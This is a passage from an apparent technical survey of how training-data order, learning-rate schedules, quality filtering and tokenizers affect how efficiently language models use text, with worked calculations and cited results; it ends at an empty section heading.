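To sort a corpus, a program gives each document a difficulty score. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, started with 15 possible scores and kept six that overlapped little:

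- the length of the document in tokens
- how far a compression program can shrink it, since repetitive text shrinks more
- the variety of its vocabulary
- its readability, based on the length of words and sentences
- the number of tokens per word, which is higher for rare words
- how badly a simple language model predicts it

There are two main arguments for starting with easy text. The first is that a model that hasn't yet learned common words and grammar may learn little from a passage that depends on them. The second is that easy passages may produce more consistent updates. The direction of an update depends partly on which passages happen to be in the batch, and it may vary less when the passages are simple.

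### Easy text first

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks. With most of the difficulty measures used to sort the text, models trained on sorted text scored higher than those trained on shuffled text until about 4 billion tokens. The lead then shrank, and the models trained on sorted text finished with about the same scores or slightly better ones.

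The researchers report that models trained with curricula reached the performance of the model trained on shuffled data in 18 to 45 percent fewer steps, though the 45 percent figure is for reaching 99.5 percent of that performance. The largest saving for matching it fully was 42 percent, a multiplier of 1.7. That curriculum went from easy to hard ten times during training.

That result is probably too optimistic, because it is the best from many combinations of scores and schedules, and because all the models trained at a fixed learning rate, while developers normally lower the rate towards the end. Part of the gain also came from the choice of text rather than its order. The researchers took only the text that a sorted run had used up to its best point, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it. This model beat the ordinary shuffled one but did worse than the sorted one.

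A curriculum may work better as a warm-up. Models trained on 10 billion sorted tokens and then 10 billion shuffled ones did 2.6 to 3.5 percent better than a model trained only on shuffled text. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the improvement was about 3.1 percent.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for much longer. They gave models with 14 to 410 million parameters the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. The order made little difference up to 60 billion tokens. Later, the loss of the smaller models trained on shuffled text began to rise, while training on sorted text was more stable. The difference had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters, and there was also little difference in a comparison at 1 billion.

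Sorting prevented a problem found only in very small models. Their output layer is too narrow to represent all the distinctions in the text, and it can deteriorate during very long training. For the smallest model, 300 billion tokens is over 20,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 times the ratio for Llama 3-70B.

Sorting also changed when the models saw each subject. The word-frequency order put much of the computer code early and many general web pages late, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of grammar question by about 9 percentage points on average, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on grammar questions about phrases such as "at most" by about 14.

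A test with larger models is even harder to interpret. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two models with 7 billion parameters after 10 billion tokens, one trained on shuffled data and the other with its ordinary prose sorted from simple to complex vocabulary. With sorted prose, loss per byte was 3 to 9 percent higher on three general benchmarks, slightly lower on mathematics, and 0.81 bits instead of 1.99 on code. The developers sorted only the prose and left the code shuffled, so the large improvement on code probably has some other cause, such as a problem with the unsorted run.

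The best evidence for a lasting gain comes from a much more selective curriculum in *What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a model to learn early how to find a previous occurrence of a word and copy what had followed it. They measured which passages most helped a model acquire this skill, and put 1.2 billion tokens of them at the start of a 100-billion-token run. The rest of the run used ordinary sampling, and the comparison run used the same total set of text.

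The model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, matched the comparison run's final validation result after 82 billion tokens, a multiplier of about 1.2, and stayed ahead to the end. In a separate test with a 160-million-parameter model, changing only the order of a fixed set of passages improved predictions overall and on mathematics and code, but not on web text.

Measured effects on training may be a better guide to ordering data than hand-designed difficulty scores. Curricula did poorly in the BabyLM Challenge, but *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports that ordering passages by their influence on training improved Llama-style models by up to 4.6 percentage points over random order.

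### Why the best text can be wasted at the end

Models partly forget what they learned earlier, which is a reason to put the best text last. But the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, is usually lowest at the end of training. If it falls to a 300th of its peak, text seen then changes the model only about a 300th as much as it would have at the peak.

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text, with the documents either shuffled or sorted from the lowest to the highest quality score. At a constant learning rate, sorting gave a much lower loss than shuffling. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed during training, and it almost vanished when the decay was long or steep.

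They also tried keeping the rate constant and averaging the parameters of the last six saved copies of the model. Averaging removes some of the noise that a falling rate would otherwise remove. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Learning rate | Shuffled (percent) | Best text last (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall throughout | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Constant, then a steep fall | 50.6 | 50.3 |
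| Constant, with averaging | 49.9 | 51.0 |

With averaging, sorting added one point, but the result was only 0.4 points above the best shuffled model. Combining sorting and averaging with a milder fall in the learning rate, to about a third of its peak, increased the gain to 1.64 points. The benefit is small, and a developer who sorts the text without changing the learning rate may get none.

Giving up the usual fall in learning rate also means that a model needs more text to reach the same loss. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter while lowering the learning rate steadily to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. The better schedule therefore cut the text needed by a factor of 2.5, more than any of the easy-to-hard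 curricula above.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, explain the conflict with a simplified regression model. After training for time T, its reducible error is roughly

T^(−s) + η × ∫ K(T − t) × σ²(t)/b(t) dt

The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and the constant s sets how quickly it shrinks. The second term is accumulated noise, where η is the learning rate, σ²(t) is the noise in the text used at time t, b(t) is the batch size, and K(T − t) is the share of that noise still present at the end of training. K is small for early text and large for late text, because later training gradually removes the noise from earlier text. With a fixed batch size, clean text is therefore most useful at the end of training.

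Larger batches also reduce noise, much as a lower learning rate does. If noise is the main obstacle and the batch size already grows optimally, the theory predicts that the position of the clean text makes no difference. This fits the results of Luo and colleagues, since a falling learning rate already provides much of the benefit of putting clean text at the end.

Zhu and colleagues propose using smaller batches when training reaches the good text, so the model gets more updates from it, and larger batches at the very end. They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, using 108 billion tokens in the final stage. Average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with a learning rate that stayed constant and then fell steeply, and 3 points higher than with one that fell gradually.

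The best position for high-quality text may also be well before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this by placing the same high-quality text in a different tenth of each training run. The researchers also measured a finished model's loss on its training batches, in their original order. The high-quality text helped most in the part of training where this loss was lowest, which was just before a sudden drop in the learning rate. They used the method to improve a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

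### High-quality text in the final stage

Most developers order their training data in broad stages rather than sorting every document. They train on general web text first and then switch to a smaller, better collection with more mathematics, code and other specialist material, a stage known as mid-training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens and then again on the best 1 trillion of them. The average score on more than 50 tests levelled off during the first stage and rose again when the second began. But no comparison run repeated a random 1 trillion tokens, so it is unclear how much the choice of text contributed.

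The effect of data order also depends on the learning rate. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds that using more curated text in the last tenth of training gives the best results if the learning rate stays constant until then and then falls steeply. If the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, the same change in data slightly lowers the average score.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing ordinary web text into the specialist text at the end of training, known as replay, often works better than training on the specialist text alone. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, using only 4 million unique tokens of specialist text. The multipliers below are for the specialist text.

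| Specialist text | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay, with some specialist text early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Computer code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

In the fine-tuning tests, the second stage began with a new learning-rate schedule, as it would when a developer adapts a finished model. In the mid-training tests, one schedule covered both stages. The last column gives the best result when the researchers could also move specialist text into the first stage. Replay no longer helped once most of that text was in the first stage.

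The learning rate had an even larger effect. For mathematics, lowering the rate only in the last tenth of training, instead of throughout, gave a multiplier of about 28. All the mathematical text came at the end, so under the gradual schedule the model trained on it when the rate was already close to zero.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) helps explain why replay works. In its main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model trains on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that include a fixed amount of mathematics. Replay spreads the mathematics over more steps, so some of it comes earlier. When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, replay lowered the loss on mathematics, because the model saw the earlier mathematics while the rate was still high. When the rate was constant, replay raised the loss, and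 keeping all the mathematics for the end worked best.

In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics first appeared and lowering it only in the last 10 to 40 percent of the period that included mathematics. Replay may have a second benefit when specialist text repeats many times, as it did for Kotha and Liang, because fresh text between the repeats delays overfitting.

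Replay also helped when Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters. It improved success at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent. Replay thus makes scarce specialist text more useful, but the multipliers exclude the ordinary text, which was fresh and plentiful, so they can't be applied to the whole stock of public text.

### Training on artificial sequences first

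Pre-pretraining first trains a model on sequences that contain no human language. One kind consists of matching brackets, such as ([]){}, where the model has to track which brackets are still open. Another comes from cellular automata, grids in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from those of its neighbours. To predict the next grid, the model has to infer the rule. A computer can produce unlimited amounts of both, and researchers hope the model learns to track long-range connections before it trains on any scarce text.

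In 2025, Hu and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model needed 33 percent fewer tokens of English after training on brackets, a multiplier of 1.5. But this result came from a single run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar tested the method in six European languages, with four bracket languages, two tokenizers and three random seeds. Each model trained on about 655 million tokens of natural language.

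The smallest models covered 48 combinations of language, brackets and tokenizer. All three seeds showed a gain in 20 combinations and a loss in six, while the other 22 gave mixed results. If the method had no effect, chance would produce about six consistent gains, so the method probably has some benefit. However, the benefit depends heavily on the setup. Seven of the 20 gains were in English, and 15 came with the Llama tokenizer, compared with five for Gemma's. The tokenizers' results may differ because the researchers wrote each bracket as a number, which Gemma's tokenizer splits into digits.

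*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* finds that earlier gains from pre-pretraining also depended on the model's random starting parameters. In a repeat of a cellular-automata experiment with a 400-million-parameter model, pre-pretraining improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4 percent. Changing the scale of some starting parameters improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9 percent, and adding pre-pretraining then made no difference.

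Even with well-chosen starting parameters, adding artificial sequences helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but the benefit disappeared by 1 billion tokens. Riazhskykh and colleagues used 655 million tokens, which is between these sizes and may be another reason for their mixed results.

The comparison is less favourable when the artificial sequences and the natural text share a fixed compute budget. With 100 million tokens of natural text, spending that budget on more passes over the text gave a lower loss than using any of the artificial data. However, the budget allowed only about three passes, and repetition still works well at that point. The experiment doesn't show what would happen once further passes stopped helping.

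Pre-pretraining did not help when natural text was plentiful. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens did no better when 1 percent of those tokens came from artificial sequences of brackets or cellular automata. In separate runs, models quickly lost the ability to predict the artificial sequences after switching to natural language. Mixing the sequences in throughout training preserved that ability but did not significantly improve predictions of natural text.

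## Does choosing better text save more than it discards?

Developers also decide which text to leave out. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a well-known public training set, keep only about 2 percent of the tokens in a web crawl. The filters drop non-English pages, repetitive pages and pages that a quality classifier scores poorly.

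Selection lets a model reach a given loss with fewer tokens, but it also shrinks the stock. Suppose a developer keeps a fraction f of the text, and each kept token is worth m average ones. The supply then lasts longer only if

m × f > 1

A filter that keeps a tenth of the text has to make each remaining token worth more than ten average ones. This is harder than it sounds. Let d be what an average discarded token would add for a model that already has the kept text. The two parts make up the whole, so

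m × f + d × (1 − f) = 1

and m × f exceeds 1 only if d is negative. It isn't enough for the discarded text to be useless. Adding it back has to make the model worse, either by teaching it something false or by taking up training steps and parameters that better text needed.

At the compute budgets of current models, selecting better text mostly saves compute. Large models can learn something even from very poor text if they are trained enough, so aggressive filtering wastes some of the available text when compute is plentiful.

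### Hard examples and easy ones

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) set out the theory behind selection in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They argue that error falls only as a power law in the amount of data, like the data term in the Chinchilla law, because many examples are redundant. They work out the consequences for a perceptron, a simple program that sorts points into two classes by drawing a flat boundary between them.

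A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" has to find the teacher's boundary from the labels. Let α be the number of labelled points divided by the number of dimensions. With random points, the student's error eventually falls as 1/α, so halving it takes twice as many points. A point far from the boundary teaches the student little, because the student would have classified it correctly anyway. A point close to the boundary helps to pin down where the boundary lies. Pruning therefore has four steps:

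1. Train a rough student briefly on all the points.
2. Calculate each point's margin, y × (J · x), where x is the point, y is its label (1 or −1) and J is the rough student's parameters. A small margin means a hard point.
3. Keep the fraction f of points with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student on those points alone.

If the fraction kept, f, stays fixed as the dataset grows, the error at first falls exponentially but then returns to the 1/α rate. To prolong the fast decline, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction as the dataset grows. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of points kept, because each one still adds about 1.4 bits about the boundary. With random points, the information per point shrinks towards zero.

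This decline is exponential in the number of points kept, but the number of raw points has to grow faster than the number kept. The method therefore reduces the amount of training without reducing the amount of raw data needed. The teacher's labels are also always right, so training on the discarded points could never hurt an ideal student, and m × f cannot exceed 1.

Which examples to keep depends on how many there are. When data is plentiful, the student model easily learns roughly where the boundary lies, and hard examples help refine it. Training only on hard examples leads to overfitting when data is scarce, so it is better to keep the easy ones. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures.

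The ranking also has to be accurate. If the rough student's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24 percent of a large dataset brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that pruning by score generally fails when it keeps 30 percent of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law.

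The exponential decline is a theoretical result for perceptrons. On three sets of images, Sorscher and colleagues found that error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. But on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most rankings did poorly, and the best could discard only about 20 percent of the images without losing much accuracy. That makes m about 1.25 and f 0.8, so m × f is 1. The discarded images were redundant, and leaving them out saved compute but no data.

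### Early results with language models

Text has no labels, so researchers had to find other ways to rank it. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) ranked text by its perplexity under a language model. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) turned each document into a list of numbers representing its content. They removed documents with nearly the same meaning, grouped the rest into clusters, and discarded the most typical documents in each cluster.

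When D4 kept a quarter of the documents, a 6.7-billion-parameter model needed about 20 percent fewer training steps to match the perplexity of an ordinary one. This saved about 4,300 hours of processor time, while selecting the text took 888. But 20 percent fewer steps means each selected token is worth only 1.25 average tokens. That makes m × f about 0.31, which would be a large loss if the goal were to stretch a fixed stock of text.

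Tirumala and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on a fixed stock of 40 billion tokens. Two passes over the half that D4 selected gave a perplexity of 16.10 on text from outside general web crawls, compared with 16.27 for one pass over everything and 16.39 for two passes over a random half. But selection made predictions of ordinary web pages worse, so both the size and the direction of its effect depend on the test.

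Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that a simple classifier selected training text better than perplexity or document clustering did. They trained it to tell ordinary web pages from two collections of helpful answers, one of them from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Their dataset, DCLM-Baseline, is the top-scoring tenth of web documents that had already passed simpler filters.

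### A filter below the line

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) reports one of the largest gains from selection. Its method, BETR, ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers trained over 500 models, using up to about 10^22 operations each. Models trained on the top 10 percent of tokens needed 4.7 times less compute to reach a given average score on ten benchmarks than models trained without further filtering.

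In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows with roughly the square root of compute. A 4.7-fold saving in compute therefore means a saving in tokens of about √4.7, or 2.2, which makes m × f 0.22. Even if the whole saving came from using fewer tokens, m × f would be only 0.47. The benchmark that improved most, a set of school science questions, had a 10.4-fold compute saving, for which m × f barely reaches the break-even value of 1 on that generous assumption.

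Filtering can also leave too little text to train a large model. The top tenth of one of the two corpora is only 630 billion tokens, while developers of production models often train on over 15 trillion. The gain also depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. On 39 other tests, the model trained on this text scored 44.2, while one trained on text selected by the DataComp-LM classifier scored 46.3.

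Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, give values for different levels of quality. They sorted web text into six groups, from the best 5 percent to the worst 20 percent, and fitted a scaling law to 27 models trained on different mixtures. In their fit, the value of a token falls by about 60 percent from each group to the next. These are the resulting figures for a developer who keeps only the best text:

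| Share of text kept | Worth of a kept token (m) | m × f |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6.2 | 0.31 |
| 20 percent | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| 40 percent | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| 80 percent | 1.2 | 0.99 |

The best 40 percent of the text contains nearly 90 percent of the value, so a moderate filter discards little of that value. But the law assumes that every token has a positive value, and this assumption alone keeps m × f below 1. The training mixtures also left out the worst fifth of the text, so its value in the fit is an extrapolation.

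### A filter above the line

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb, the corpus it was selected from, which is ten times larger. All models in a comparison trained on the same total number of tokens. Across a wide range of compute budgets, ten passes over the smaller corpus gave a higher average score on 22 benchmarks than one pass over the larger one. This means m × f was above 1 and, because f was one tenth, m was above 10.

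This result required stronger regularization. For models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over the same number of fresh, selected tokens scored 0.550.

Much of that m comes from repetition. Under the 2023 law of Muennighoff and colleagues, ten passes are equivalent to about 7.8 passes of fresh text, so better quality has to account for a factor of only 1.3. Even if repetition were half as effective, the factor would be about 2.6, which would put m × f at 0.26. The experiment shows that selected text is better when the number of training steps is fixed, but not whether it is still better when the developer can also repeat the larger corpus. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would beat heavy repetition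 of DCLM-Baseline.

### The best filter depends on compute

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure the trade-off between quality and repetition in detail, using models that match pictures with captions. It compared training on a full set of 128 million captioned images with training on the 10 percent kept by a popular filter. After 128 million training examples, including repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was well ahead. Beyond 450 million, when that model had seen each of its images more than 30 times, the model trained on the full set did better.

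Their scaling law gives each quality group its own starting value b, which halves every τ passes:

value on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

In their fit, the best tenth of the images was less useful after four passes than the fourth-best tenth was on its first pass. A developer with more compute should therefore add lower-quality data rather than keep repeating the best. These models learn by comparing many image and caption pairs at once, so the four-pass figure probably doesn't apply to language models.

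The direction of the effect seems to carry over. According to Liu and colleagues' law, a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens available should train almost entirely on the best 20 percent if it trains on 300 billion tokens in total. If it trains on 1 trillion, 21 percent of those tokens should come from the next-best group. Even this looser mix relies heavily on repetition, with about 16 passes over the best 5 percent of the text.

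Sedova and colleagues found that when the top 1 percent of a corpus held only 26 million tokens, loosening the filter worked better than repeating that text. With five or ten times as much text available, the trade-off disappeared and the quality of each token mattered most.

Mizrahi and colleagues see a similar trend even without repetition. The best share to keep rose from 3 percent at 10^20 operations to 30 percent at 10^23. They fit this as

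percentage kept = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is training compute. The formula reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10^25 operations, well within the range of recent large models. However, it is probably unreliable that far out, and the shift was much slower when they trained a model of fixed size for longer. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments with a quality classifier and finds no clear trend, and its explanation for the disagreement is that the BETR result relies on extrapolation.

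### Training on the unfiltered web

The strongest evidence against filtering comes from Mohri and colleagues. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from a raw web crawl and made five filtered versions that kept 2 to 50 percent of it. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for up to 100 billion tokens, and measured the loss on three cleaner datasets.

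The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little compute but the best with the most compute, even though over 70 percent of its tokens had failed the English-language filter and the tests were in English. This advantage required both a large model and long training. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, while the smallest model showed no sign of doing so on four of the five.

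Next, they deliberately added junk. Random strings of letters hurt small models but made little difference to large ones. Web pages with their words in random order helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model trained on the sample plus these scrambled pages overtook one trained on the sample alone, except when the scrambled pages outnumbered the originals eight to one. A scrambled page about France still contains "Paris" and "France" together, so the model can learn that they are related.

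The explanation they offer is that a large enough model can handle good and bad text with separate parts of its parameters, so the two don't interfere. They prove this for a very simple linear model. Text that looks reliable but is wrong should still do harm. In another simple model, filtering lowers the loss on a factual question by

−log(p + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the share of relevant text that supports the right answer, and r is the filter's keep rate for wrong text divided by its keep rate for right text. If p is 0.9, a perfect filter (r = 0) lowers the loss by about 0.11, while one that is twice as likely to keep wrong text as right text (r = 2) raises it by about 0.10. When a language model was used to check web pages on four academic subjects, documents supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. This suggests that filtering can lower the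 loss only slightly on such questions, although the check was small and used pages crawled before 2023, when AI-generated pages were not yet common.

The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grows quickly with the size of the crawl. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb-style filtering after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. The researchers estimate, by extrapolating to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, that unfiltered text becomes the better choice at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing pretraining runs.

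Four passes with that much compute would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate also extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl. It may be too low if better regularization would have helped the filtered sets, which are repeated more often. The highest weight decay in these tests was 0.5, below the best values Kim and colleagues found. But these tests used high learning rates, which strengthen the effect of a given weight decay, so the difference may be small.

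The BETR formula implies that filtering stops helping at about 25,000 times less compute than Mohri and colleagues estimate. But BETR selects from text that other filters have already cleaned, while Mohri and colleagues start from the raw crawl. Removing the worst web text will probably remain worthwhile for many years, but keeping only the best tenth of the cleaned text may already be too strict for the largest models.

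### When selection saves text, compute or neither

Selection saves compute when there is far more text than one training run can use. A developer who has enough compute for only one pass over a tenth of the web loses nothing by choosing the best tenth. The main D4 and BETR results come from this setting.

Selecting better text saves text when the discarded part would harm the model. This is most likely with a small model, a short training run or a corpus with many false statements. Small models and short runs are rarely relevant to exhaustion, because a developer who is short of text but not of compute can train a larger model for longer.

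Strict selection can backfire when compute is plentiful. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the top quality tier got worse once training exceeded about 10^21 operations, probably because they had used up the good text and begun to overfit. Keeping the lower tiers and labelling each document with its quality worked better than discarding those tiers.

Developers can also repeat good text more often than poor text, which gives some of the benefit of filtering while discarding less text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, tested this with 1-billion-parameter models that repeated text as often as a planned run of 4.5 trillion tokens would. Repeating the better documents more often beat a simple quality cutoff at every level of repetition tested. Fang and colleagues found a smaller advantage when choosing 138 billion training tokens from a limited corpus.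 Using up to five copies of a document, with more copies of better ones, scored 41.2 on their benchmarks, compared with 40.4 for using five copies of only the best documents.

The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues already discounts low-quality text, so a gain from stricter filtering can't simply be added to it. If larger models can use more of the text that filters now discard, the effective stock of text will grow with compute.

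## How does the tokenizer change the count of text and what is learned per byte?

Forecasts of exhaustion count text in tokens, but the length of a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text for a model. Longer tokens lower the count for the same web text without changing what there is to learn from it. A tokenizer can also affect how well a model learns from a given text. So far, better tokenizers have mostly reduced compute, and the one large reduction in the amount of text needed came with billions of extra parameters.

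### How a tokenizer splits text

Virtually all current large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026). Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for each English letter, space or punctuation mark. BPE builds its vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, from a sample of text:

1. Start with the 256 possible bytes as tokens.
2. Find the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample, such as "t" followed by "he".
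3. Add the merged token "the" to the vocabulary and replace the pair with it throughout the sample.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often 100,000 tokens or more.

Ordinary BPE never merges across a space, so a token is at most one word. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction late in tokenizer training, so common phrases can become single tokens. BPE splits the paper's 40-byte example, "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way.", into 13 tokens, one for each word and punctuation mark, for an average of 3.1 bytes per token. SuperBPE splits it into seven, for an average of 5.7.

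A larger vocabulary also makes tokens longer. *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. The effect levels off at larger sizes. In the sample that Liu and colleagues used, a BPE vocabulary of 200,000 averaged 4.45 bytes per token, and even a separate token for every word would have averaged only 4.68.

### Bits per byte

Suppose that two models, one with each tokenizer, give the Milky Way sentence the same total loss of 40 bits. The loss per token is 3.1 bits with BPE and 5.7 with SuperBPE, although the models predict the sentence equally well. Dividing by bytes instead gives 1 bit per byte for both. For a loss in natural logarithms, the conversion is

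bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. One model, with 349 million parameters, has a loss of 2.673 nats per token. Its tokens average 3.356 bytes, so its loss is 1.149 bits per byte.

Bits per byte is not perfectly neutral between tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that untrained models, which give every token the same probability, get different scores with different tokenizers. On English web text, an untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

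They also compared models trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents. Bits per byte had almost no correlation with scores on the grammar test BLiMP and only a weak one (−0.30) with scores on the mathematics test GSM8K. One reason is that bits per byte depends on the whole wording of an answer, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model prefers. The benchmark scores were also noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Bits per byte is still the best way to compare how well models predict the same text, but a small difference is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

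### Recounting the web

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, has 250 billion pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of text each. That is about 1.75 × 10^15 bytes, before any adjustment for quality or repetition.

| Bytes per token | Indexed web in tokens |
|---|---|
| 2 | 875 trillion |
| 4 | about 440 trillion |
| 5 | 350 trillion |
| 6.1 (SuperBPE) | about 290 trillion |

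They report a median of 510 trillion tokens, although combining their central values, including 4 bytes per token, would give 440 trillion. The difference arises because they gave each quantity a log-normal distribution and combined random draws. The median of a log-normal distribution is the geometric mean of the ends of its range, which for 2 to 5 bytes per token is √(2 × 5), or about 3.2. Dividing by 3.2 instead of 4 gives about 550 trillion tokens.

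This probably explains why the median is higher than the simple product, but it does not reproduce 510 trillion exactly. The range for the number of pages, 100 billion to 1,200 billion, has a geometric midpoint of about 350 billion, which would raise the median to about 770 trillion. The simulation must have used slightly different distributions from the ones these ranges imply. The tokenizer is a minor source of uncertainty because the range for bytes per token spans a factor of only 2.5, compared with 12 for the number of pages.

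A coarser tokenizer does not by itself delay the exhaustion of public text, because it reduces the token counts of the training set and the available text by the same factor. Suppose a developer trains on 60 trillion bytes of text. At 4 bytes per token, the dataset has 15 trillion tokens and the indexed web has about 440 trillion. At 6 bytes per token, the dataset has 10 trillion and the web has about 290 trillion. In both cases, the web is about 29 times the size of the dataset.

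Longer tokens could bring the exhaustion of public text slightly closer. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained about 1,300 models and found that the compute-optimal amount of English text is roughly 60 bytes per parameter, whatever the length of the tokens. Longer tokens reduce the compute needed to process each byte, so the same total compute can train a larger model on more text. By their formula, going from 4 to 6 bytes per token raises the optimal amount of text by about 20 percent.

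A tokenizer saves text only if the model reaches fewer bits per byte from the same number of bytes.

### Larger vocabularies and longer tokens

*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) concluded that larger models need larger vocabularies, and that Llama 2-70B should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. With compute held equal, enlarging a vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 29.1 to 32.0. But longer tokens allow a model to be trained on more text for the same compute, so this result does not show that it learned more from each byte.

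Limisiewicz and colleagues also held compute equal. The table gives the lowest bits per byte they reached with each tokenizer, including a BPE tokenizer with 90 percent of its vocabulary disabled.

| Compute (operations) | Characters (1.0 bytes per token) | Reduced BPE (3.7) | Full BPE (4.6) | SuperBPE (6.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 | 1.068 |
| 10^20 | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
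| 2 × 10^21 | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

The advantage of the full vocabulary disappears at the largest budget. Under the fitted law, the best model with the reduced vocabulary also reads about 9 percent less text at that budget, which implies a small data-efficiency multiplier of roughly 1.1. The difference in loss is tiny. The trend towards shorter tokens cannot continue indefinitely, because the formula for these tokenizers gives an optimal length of less than one byte before compute reaches 10^25 operations.

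Training on single characters did not reduce the amount of text needed. If we interpolate in the table and apply the same law, a model using full BPE reaches the character model's best score of 0.903 with about a fifth less text and a sixth of the compute.

SuperBPE saves compute but apparently not text. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with equal compute, which let the SuperBPE model read 41 percent more text than the BPE model. It averaged 43.8 percent over 30 tasks, compared with 39.8 percent for BPE, though the extra text may account for part of that gain. Even with more text, it had a slightly worse 0.7482 bits per byte, compared with 0.7465 for BPE, so its data-efficiency multiplier by that measure is below about 0.7.

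An 11-billion-parameter SuperBPE model, trained on almost the same number of bytes as the BPE model and with the same total compute, reached 0.7445 bits per byte, an improvement of 0.002. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts an improvement of about 0.006 from the extra parameters alone. A developer with little text but plenty of compute would probably do better to enlarge the model and keep ordinary BPE.

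### Over-tokenized inputs

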